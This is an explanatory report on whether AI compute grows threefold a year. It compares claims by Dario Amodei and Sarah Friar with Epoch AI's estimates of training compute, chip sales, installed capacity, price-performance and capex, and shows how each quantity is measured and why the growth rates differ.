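# Threefold annual growth in AI compute: whether the trend holds and whether capital plans depend on it

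## What the threefold claim says

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from specialised chips that work together by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few other firms design these chips. People in the industry often say that AI compute grows about threefold a year. This threefold claim can refer to the chips that the whole industry adds in a year, all the chips in existence, one company's capacity, or the size of the largest training runs. These have not all grown at the same rate.

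The best-known version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts (GW) of compute that year and said the amount "goes up by roughly 3x a year". That gives 30 to 40 GW in 2027, perhaps 100 GW in 2028 and perhaps 300 GW in 2029. He put the price at $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt and concluded that the industry would reach multiple trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. He said he was doing the sums in his head. He also did not think the tripling could last, because the size of the economy eventually limits spending on compute. He expects this limit to apply even though he thinks AI will raise economic growth to perhaps 10 or 20 per cent a year.

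A month earlier, Sarah Friar (2026), chief financial officer of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's compute grew "3X year over year", from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. That is a 9.5-fold increase in two years.

Amodei was projecting how much compute the whole industry adds each year, while Friar was reporting the total capacity available to one company. A single company can triple its capacity by taking a larger share of existing chips, but the industry can only grow by making more of them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year before. So some of OpenAI's tripling came from its larger share.

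### FLOP, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. Developers measure the size of a training run, the process that produces a model, by its total number of FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run behind Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A developer can do more FLOP with the same chips by running them for longer, so training compute can grow faster than the stock of hardware.

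Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. This method counts only peak speed, but memory and the links between chips also limit what a data centre can do, and a measure that includes them can grow at quite a different rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its peak compute grew 2.6-fold.

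A data centre's size in gigawatts (GW) is the electric power it can draw, in billions of watts. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and a whole site draws roughly twice as much as its chips because servers, networking and cooling also need power. A 1 GW site therefore holds about half a million chips. Companies do not always say whether their figures cover the whole site or only the computing equipment. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's figures cover only the computing equipment. If they cover the whole site, Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute would be up to 30 per cent lower.

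Compute grows faster when measured in H100e than in gigawatts, because each generation of chips does more work per watt, about 40 per cent more per year. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute triples each year in gigawatts but quadruples in H100e, from about 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 386,000 and then 1.7 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single data centre doubles every ten months, a 2.3-fold increase each year, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase.

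The watts per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same pace. Tripling the gigawatts added each year therefore takes about three times the money each year. Tripling the H100e added takes only about twice the money, since a dollar of chips has bought around 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Amodei stated his projection in gigawatts, which makes it more demanding than a threefold projection in H100e. In H100e, it would mean roughly fourfold growth in yearly additions, compared with the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

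### Installed compute and compute additions

Installed compute is the stock of all AI chips in existence or in service at a given date. Compute additions are a flow, the computing power of the chips that suppliers sell or operators install over a period. Amodei's figures are additions and Friar's are a stock, though additions of 0.4 GW in 2024 and about 1.3 GW in 2025 can be calculated from hers.

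Annual additions and total capacity can grow at very different rates. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of all AI data centres in late 2025 at roughly "tens of gigawatts". If it was 20 GW, and Amodei's additions arrive on schedule at 12.5 GW in 2026, 35 GW in 2027, 100 GW in 2028 and 300 GW in 2029, the total rises to 32.5 GW, 67.5 GW, 167.5 GW and 467.5 GW at the end of those years. The total therefore grows by factors of 1.6, 2.1, 2.5 and 2.8, getting closer to tripling as recent additions make up more of it, while the additions themselves triple or nearly triple each year. A larger starting total would make the early growth even slower.

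Installed capacity also lags when growth in additions slows. If additions stopped growing after 2029 and stayed at 300 GW a year, installed capacity would still rise by almost two thirds in 2030, so someone who watches only installed capacity would notice the slowdown late.

Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

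### Training, research and inference

AI developers divide their compute between training, research and inference. Training produces a model. Research covers the experiments that come before, most of which never lead to a product. Inference is running a finished model to answer users or do work, and it brings in the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and the other two uses, which had the larger share in 2024. Most of that 2024 share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

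Because these shares change, a company's total compute can triple while the compute used to train its largest model grows faster or slower. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, well above the threefold figures cited so far.

### Owning compute and renting it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies, which pay the capex and charge by the year. A price "per gigawatt" can therefore mean the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity or the cost of renting it for a year, and the two differ by a factor of two or three.

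Amodei's $10 billion to $15 billion is a yearly price. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, another of Dwarkesh Patel's guests, gave a rental cost of roughly $10 billion a gigawatt, which supports that reading. Building costs more than a year's rent. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1.1 GW, took $35 billion in capital, or about $32 billion per gigawatt, even with Amazon's relatively cheap chips. Two to three years of rent would equal that capital cost, not counting electricity and staff.

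Renting 300 GW at Amodei's price would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Building 300 GW within one year at New Carlisle's price would cost about $9.5 trillion, close to a tenth of the world's current annual economic output.

### The arithmetic of tripling

Something that grows threefold a year doubles about every 7.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 3) and grows by about 32 per cent a quarter, a rate that can be compared with quarterly accounts. It reaches 27 times its starting size after three years and 243 times after five. Tripling 10 to 15 GW three times gives 270 to 405 GW, so Amodei's 300 GW for 2029 is towards the low end of his own range.

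Analysts also express growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, per year. The table converts between the forms for rates common in discussions of AI compute.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | 8× | 32× |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 16× | 98× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 27× | 243× |
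| 4× | 6 months | 0.60 | 64× | 1,024× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 125× | 3,125× |

The difference between 2.5-fold and threefold annual growth is small over one year, but over five years compute grows about 98-fold at the lower rate and 243-fold at the higher one.

### Why forecasters and investors need the number

People who forecast AI progress use compute growth as an input to their models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a figure called the time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This figure doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly.

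In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and the compute used for experiments determines how fast the algorithms improve. If both kinds of compute grow in step, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving one halves the other. Because growth compounds, half of threefold growth is about 1.7 times a year, and a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. When they used OpenAI's own spending projection, in which growth slows from about 2028, the projected date for AI that completes month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay was seven years.

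The test of the theory was modest, covering two families of models in which the algorithms stay fixed and only the compute varies. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, with some levelling off at the high end. The larger weakness is the theory's assumption that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This excludes the possibility that AI systems do the research themselves and speed it up without more chips.

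Other forecasts depend on compute in a similar way. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models compute as growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029, with growth then slowing to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. The main milestone forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The group dates this milestone by how much "effective compute" it requires, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

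The growth rate matters to companies that pay for data centres because they have to commit early. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a company that plans for threefold annual growth orders nine times its present capacity. If demand only doubles each year, the company needs four times its present capacity and pays for more than twice what it uses. Amodei told Patel that being wrong by a single year could bankrupt a company, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was spending more cautiously than its rivals for this reason. Anthropic has since committed $895.4 billion through 2045 to compute and chip deals that it largely cannot leave, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*.

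The sums are large enough to concern people who have never invested in an AI company. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier. All of them except Microsoft now spend more on capex than their operations bring in, so lenders and shareholders have to cover the difference.

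To judge the threefold claim, a reader has to answer these questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. Which quantity has grown, in which unit, and how fast?
2. How much of that growth came from spending more money, and how much from better chips or from longer training runs?
3. What growth do the spending plans of Anthropic and OpenAI need in order to pay off?
4. Do the cloud companies and chip suppliers assume the same growth, or less?
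5. Who lends the money for the data centres, and what has to happen for the lenders to get it back?
6. What could slow the growth, and how good are the answers to those worries?
7. Which future observations should raise or lower the estimate?

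## Measuring how fast AI compute grows

Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, and the developers of the most capable models rarely disclose how much compute they used for training, so researchers have to estimate both. Most of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, so the rates below are not fully independent, and a mistake in its chip prices would affect several of them. In 2025 Pilz, Rahman and colleagues compiled a separate dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers (large groups of AI chips that work as one machine), though some of that team have also worked at Epoch AI. The newest rates, from November 2026, come from *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

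| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the top five language models | Since 2020 | 5× | Range 4–6×; few disclosed runs since early 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Compute of AI chips sold worldwide, often quoted as installed compute | Since 2022 | 3.3× | Range 2.7–4.1× | Epoch AI |
| Installed compute (all chips sold to date) | 2025 | 3× | Counts chips sold, not chips running | Epoch AI |
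| Compute additions | 2023 | About 6× | One exceptional year | Epoch AI |
| Compute additions | Since 2024 | 2.5× | May have slowed further | Epoch AI |
| World compute capacity at peak speed | Latest year | 2.6× | One year only | Epoch AI |
| World capacity to run AI agents | Latest year | 4.6× | One year only | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's capacity in GW | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 3× | Company figures | Epoch AI |
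| OpenAI's capacity in H100e | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | About 4× | Depends on an assumed mix of chips | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's compute spending | Since 2023 | 4× | Dollars, not chips | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's compute spending | Recent years | 3× | Dollars, not chips | Epoch AI |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | Dataset covers 10–20% of world total | Pilz and colleagues |
| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3× | Short period | Epoch AI |

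Most of these rates lie between 2.5 and 5, a wide gap once growth has compounded for a few years.

### Training compute and the choice of models

When something grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm rises along a straight line. Epoch AI therefore plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against the model's release date and finds the straight line that passes closest to the points:

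log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is training compute in FLOP, t is the release date in years, a is the line's starting height and b is its slope. Compute grows by a factor of 10 to the power b each year, so a slope of 0.70 means fivefold annual growth. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers draw a new list of models at random from the original, allowing repeats, and refit the line. They repeat this hundreds of times and report the range that contains 90% of the slopes. This range shows how much the result depends on a few particular models, but it doesn't account for errors in the compute estimates that grow over time or for the researchers' choice of which models to include.

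The measured growth rate depends heavily on which models are counted. In 2022 Epoch AI had compute estimates for 98 "notable" models, meaning models that were highly cited, set a record on a well-known test, had historical importance or were widely used. Their training compute had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 models and got 4.1-fold. Because notable models can be small and most people who ask about AI compute care about the largest, Epoch AI also looked at models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. Under the definition of a large model that Epoch AI had used two years earlier, the same data and period gave 3.7-fold.

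A single straight line also fits the largest models badly. A line that bends around 2018, with slower growth afterward, fits much better. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University placed the bend around 2017, using Epoch AI's data and a stricter definition of the largest models. Epoch AI suggests that before the bend, researchers were running experiments that were small for the chips available and easy to scale up, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. It says it is not confident in this explanation.

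The slope of the line after the bend depends on whether it includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. They used so much compute for their time that including them raises the start of the line and makes later growth look slower.

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | Range |
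|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models, 2022 estimate | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 3.8–5.3× |
| All notable models, 2024 estimate | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Ten largest, without the AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| OpenAI's main GPT models only | Five models | 10.9× | 4.0–62.6× |

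The language models deserve the most weight, because they are what AI developers now build data centres to train and run. From 2017 to 2024, compute for notable language models grew more than ninefold a year, but it started far below that of the largest systems of other kinds. Once language models caught up, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, growth fell to about fivefold a year. The last row of the table gives almost elevenfold annual growth for GPT models alone, but it covers only five models, so the range is too wide for the estimate to be reliable.

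Epoch AI later estimated that the training compute of the largest models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, which supports the estimates in the middle of the table. The figure hardly changed whether the researchers used the top 5, 10 or 15 models. Of all these fits, only the one that includes the AlphaGo systems comes near threefold.

Epoch AI also checked its rates against known models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in May 2020. Fourfold annual growth from there predicts a largest model of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and fivefold growth predicts 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the two rates predict 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵. However, Epoch AI had included both models in the data it used to calculate the rates, so a fairer test uses only data available in June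 2020. At that date, compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for the ten largest, which would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate falls in that range, but the top of the range is almost nine times the bottom.

### The largest known training run

xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Grok 4 followed in July at about 5 × 10²⁶, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. The compute used by the largest known run grew 25-fold in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or about fourfold a year. If it had grown fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have passed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026.

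Either the largest runs have stopped growing that fast or outsiders can no longer see them, and there is evidence for both. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Until then, each new GPT had used far more pretraining compute than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published that autumn, developers had found that the same extra compute improved models more in the later stages of training. They were also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". He did not expect a new run of that size until 2027.

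OpenAI's earlier models were each about 100 times larger than the one before. Repeating that jump every two years would require ten times as much compute each year, according to You, who thought this unrealistic. He thought a jump every three years, which would require roughly fivefold annual growth, might be feasible.

Developers' secrecy shows in how researchers now estimate compute. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, researchers can calculate the compute by multiplication. For this reason, Epoch AI classes its figure for Doubao-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, as high-precision. For Gemini Ultra, Epoch's researchers combined known hardware details with an inference from the model's test scores, and they rate the result low-precision. They label their estimate for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, "speculative". That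 estimate is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, and it rests largely on the reasoning that Opus 4 is bigger than an earlier Claude model whose compute is itself a guess. For xAI's largest run at the time, the estimates that Transformer found differed tenfold.

Developers occasionally correct outsiders' guesses about their models, but too rarely to establish a trend. After the academic Ethan Mollick wrote about Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic told him that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the correction on his blog.

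The fivefold rate is well supported up to early 2025 but weakly supported after that. Epoch AI counts a language model as "frontier" if it was among the five largest when it came out, and it had training-time estimates for only 38 such models since 2020. A few undisclosed runs in 2026 could shift the fit in either direction.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Chip sales give a second way to measure growth, and one that does not depend on what AI developers disclose. The chip makers are mostly listed companies, which publish their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI works from revenue to chips, and for Nvidia, the largest seller, the steps are these:

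1. Take Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware and remove a few per cent for software and cloud services. This revenue was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, $38.9 billion in the next year and $102.3 billion in the year after that.
2. Divide it among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, the new Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion.
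3. Divide each part by an average price per chip, from press reports and analysts. At $33,000 to $42,000 each, $11 billion buys between 260,000 and 330,000 Blackwell chips.
4. Convert the chips to H100e by their peak speed, and spread Nvidia's financial quarters over calendar quarters.

The last step, converting chips to H100 equivalents (H100e), can change a count a great deal. In the first quarter of 2024 Nvidia sold about 139,000 H20s, a chip it had slowed down to comply with American export rules for China, and they count as only 21,000 H100e.

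Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The Hopper estimate is close, but the Blackwell estimate is about 15 per cent too low, possibly because the researchers assigned too much of the revenue to the older generation. That mistake would also make their total in H100e too low, because a Blackwell chip is faster than a Hopper chip.

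The evidence is thinner for other makers. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, a chip designer, so the researchers start from Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue, then estimate what each chip costs to make and what margin Broadcom adds. They rely on outside analysts for Huawei, and they are least confident in their figures for Amazon. For most individual chips, the top of the 90 per cent range is about twice the bottom.

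Much of a twofold error in compute estimates cancels out when calculating growth. If every quarter's estimate were 15 per cent too low, the growth rate between quarters would still be exactly right. Only errors that change over time distort the trend, such as a price estimate that is accurate for one chip generation but not the next.

Growth was unusually fast in 2023. The chips in Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 91,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2022 and about 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023, a rise of 5.9 times. Most of the rise came from the H100, whose sales went from 32,000 to 422,000 after the launch of ChatGPT. A trend line that starts in 2022 is somewhat too steep, because Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia but only in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Those three companies were already selling AI chips before 2024, so their addition to the data looks like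 growth. They account for a quarter of all the H100e counted in the first quarter of 2024.

The world's installed AI compute is often said to have grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI describes this figure as growth in total available capacity, but Luke Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that he and his colleagues fitted the trend to the amount of compute sold each quarter, so it is the growth rate of compute additions. It also averages two very different periods. Growth was sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold in each of the next two years, which multiplies to 37.5, and the cube root of 37.5 is 3.3.

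The rate since 2024 is the better guide to the present, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at 2.5-fold a year in late October 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further within that period, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had booked no revenue from its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter. Sales come in bursts as new generations arrive. The number of Google's chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, and their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips were faster. Doubling every quarter for a year would mean sixteenfold growth, so a single quarter is weak evidence of the trend.

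### How installed compute can triple while additions grow more slowly

Epoch AI estimates that installed compute, counting every chip sold, tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100e, while that year's additions were only 2.7 times those of 2024. Both can be true because the total depends on how large last year's additions were compared with everything before them:

growth in the total = 1 + g × (last year's additions ÷ last year's total)

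Here g is the growth factor of additions, which is 2.7 for 2025. If the total tripled to 20 million in 2025, it stood at 6.7 million at the end of 2024, and suppliers added 13.3 million in 2025. Dividing 13.3 million by 2.7 gives additions of 4.9 million in 2024, or 74 per cent of the total at the end of that year. That share was unusually high because of the surge in 2023. The formula then gives 1 + 2.7 × 0.74, which is 3.

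The same calculation leaves 1.7 million H100e for all years before 2024. This is consistent with Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023, which add up to 1.6 million.

Now suppose that additions keep growing at the rate measured since 2024, 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | Additions (million H100e) | Growth in additions | Total at year end (million H100e) | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
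| 2024 | 4.9 | | 6.7 | |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 2.7× | 20.0 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33.3 | 2.5× | 53.3 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 83.3 | 2.5× | 136.7 | 2.6× |
| 2028 | 208.3 | 2.5× | 345.0 | 2.5× |

Growth in the total drifts down towards 2.5-fold a year because the share of compute less than a year old settles at 60 per cent (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5). To triple the total again in 2026, suppliers would have to add 40 million H100e instead of 33 million, which means tripling additions too. Epoch AI measured 2.6-fold growth in world compute capacity for the latest year, close to the 2.7 in the table. The tripling of installed compute in 2025 was partly an after-effect of 2023, so projecting it forward will overestimate the total even if chip sales keep growing exactly as they have since 2024.

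Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total, but this makes little difference for now. Even if operators had scrapped every chip sold before 2024, the total at the end of 2025 would be only about 8 per cent lower.

### Single companies and single sites

Only one leading developer, OpenAI, has disclosed its capacity over several years. The tripling in gigawatts that Friar reported is the firmest growth rate for any AI developer. The quadrupling in H100e also depends on an assumption about which chips OpenAI was using at each date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. If its estimate of 386,000 for a year earlier is right, capacity could have grown anywhere from 3.2-fold to 5.7-fold in 2025. Epoch AI checked its end-of-2025 estimate against press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing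 that year, which would pay for a similar number of chips at plausible rental prices.

What counts as a developer's compute is also open to dispute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute that a company uses for its own research, training and inference, whether it owns or rents the chips. This leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue from that service but does not control the chips. Including this compute would raise OpenAI's total by about 25 per cent, and by 50 per cent at most. It would change the growth rate only if this compute had been growing at a different rate from the rest.

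Anthropic's compute capacity has to be inferred from its spending. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is growth of a little over fourfold a year, in line with Epoch AI's rate. Spending is a loose measure of chips, though. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. A company that tripled its spending while paying 30 per cent more per hour would get only 2.3 times as many hours, although newer chips do more in each hour.

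Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading individual AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Companies' systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so it cannot measure the total. It is more reliable for identifying the most powerful machine, because one that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to overlook.

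The size of the largest data centre has lately grown faster. Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, put the largest in August 2024, a Google site in Nebraska, at 80,000 H100e. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100e. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the name xAI took after joining Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The fitted trend over this period is 3.3-fold a year, but it may not continue. The largest site on the builders' current schedules is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, which would mean growth of about 2.2-fold a year over those 14 months. A larger site that nobody has yet announced could raise that rate, but sites take two years to build, which leaves little time to finish one by then.

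### Chips sold, chips running and work done

A constant delay between the sale of chips and their first use does not affect the growth rate, because operating compute follows the same curve a few months later. A changing delay does affect it: if the total compute sold to date triples in a year while the delay lengthens from three months to six, operating compute grows only 2.3-fold (3 to the power 0.75). If power or buildings fell behind, growth in operating compute would slow before chip sales did.

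Installation times appear to be getting shorter, at least at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. It said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said "within weeks". But installation is only part of the delay between a recorded sale and a chip in use, because Nvidia can record a sale when it ships to a server maker, before the chips reach any data centre.

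Peak speed is a weaker proxy still for how much work chips can do. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each word or fragment of a word. Large models also run across many chips that must keep exchanging data. Arithmetic units often sit idle until data arrives. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for these limits, and applying it to chip sales gives the 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run AI agents. Total peak speed grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of peak speed could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before. Newer chips have improved more in memory and connections than in raw arithmetic. Using H100e to estimate how much AI service the industry can sell therefore understates growth, at least for that year, although H100e remains a fair guide to the number of operations that chips can perform.

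### Which quantities grow threefold

Threefold annual growth fits OpenAI best, both in the gigawatts it uses and in what it spends on compute. It also fits installed compute in 2025, though probably not in 2026, and is a little low for the record data centre since 2024. Anthropic's spending has grown more than threefold a year. The evidence up to early 2025 supports four- to fivefold growth in the training compute of top language models, and nobody outside the companies knows the rate since.

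Compute additions since 2024 have grown less than threefold a year, and Amodei's projection, which concerns additions in gigawatts, is even further from the growth recorded so far. Additions measured in H100e have grown about 2.5-fold a year, but each watt does about 1.4 times as much work as the year before, so the power of the chips added has grown only about 1.8-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.4). Nvidia's sales have grown by about 70 per cent a year since the jump in 2023, which implies a similar 1.7-fold growth in power if watts per dollar are constant. Capex at the largest cloud companies more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the pace may have picked up, but new gigawatts are not yet tripling each year as Amodei described.

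## Where the growth comes from

The quantities that people call AI compute grow at different rates because each is the product of a different set of factors. For the whole industry there are two. The computing power of the chips sold in a year equals the money buyers spend on them multiplied by the computing power that a dollar buys. Growth rates multiply in the same way:

growth in compute additions = growth in chip spending × growth in price-performance

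A developer's compute is the world's compute multiplied by the developer's share of it:

growth in a developer's compute = growth in world compute × growth in the developer's share

A training run takes up part of its developer's chips for some length of time:

growth in training compute = growth in the developer's compute × growth in the part given to the run × growth in the run's length

These equations hold by definition, so people can disagree only about the numbers that go into them. They are useful because they separate factors with very different limits. Chip spending could in principle rise until it is a large part of the world's output. A developer's share cannot pass 100 per cent, and beyond some length a training run is not worth the wait. Growth from a rising share or longer runs therefore has to end, even if it has been steady for years.

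Epoch AI currently estimates that compute additions are growing 2.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold. This implies that chip spending is growing about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49), the same pace as Nvidia's sales, on which most of the estimate is based.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The result mostly reflects Nvidia's chips, because those are most of what companies bought. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the peak performance per dollar of an H100. That comparison favors Google, because Epoch counts Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large margin.

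A dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. The trend line through those 12 quarters rises by 49 per cent a year after inflation (90 per cent range 36 to 66 per cent), or 45 per cent without adjusting for it. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 per cent a year. Epoch AI has used lower rates elsewhere, including 35 per cent in its work on the length of training runs.

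Nearly all of the gain came in the second half of the period. Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the H100. The industry's growth then came more from price-performance and less from higher spending. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to chip spending of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025.

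| Period | Growth in chip spending | Growth in price-performance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

In 2024 the extra compute came mostly from higher spending. In 2025 better chips contributed more than spending did. The 2024 figure for spending growth is somewhat too high because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only that year. For 2025, multiplying spending growth by price-performance growth gives more than the 2.7-fold growth in added compute that Epoch AI reports in H100 equivalents (H100e). One likely reason is that the price-performance series multiplies a chip's operations by the number of bits in each, while the H100e count uses only 8-bit operations.

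Gains from better chips arrive with each new generation, so the 49 per cent average is a poor guide to any single year. A forecast extrapolated from early 2024 would have included almost no gain from better chips, while one extrapolated from 2025 assumes that Nvidia's Rubin generation will be as large a step as Blackwell was.

### Memory takes a growing part of the money

AI chips hold their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data at high speed. Three companies make HBM, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 per cent of component costs in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025 for the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion a year, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

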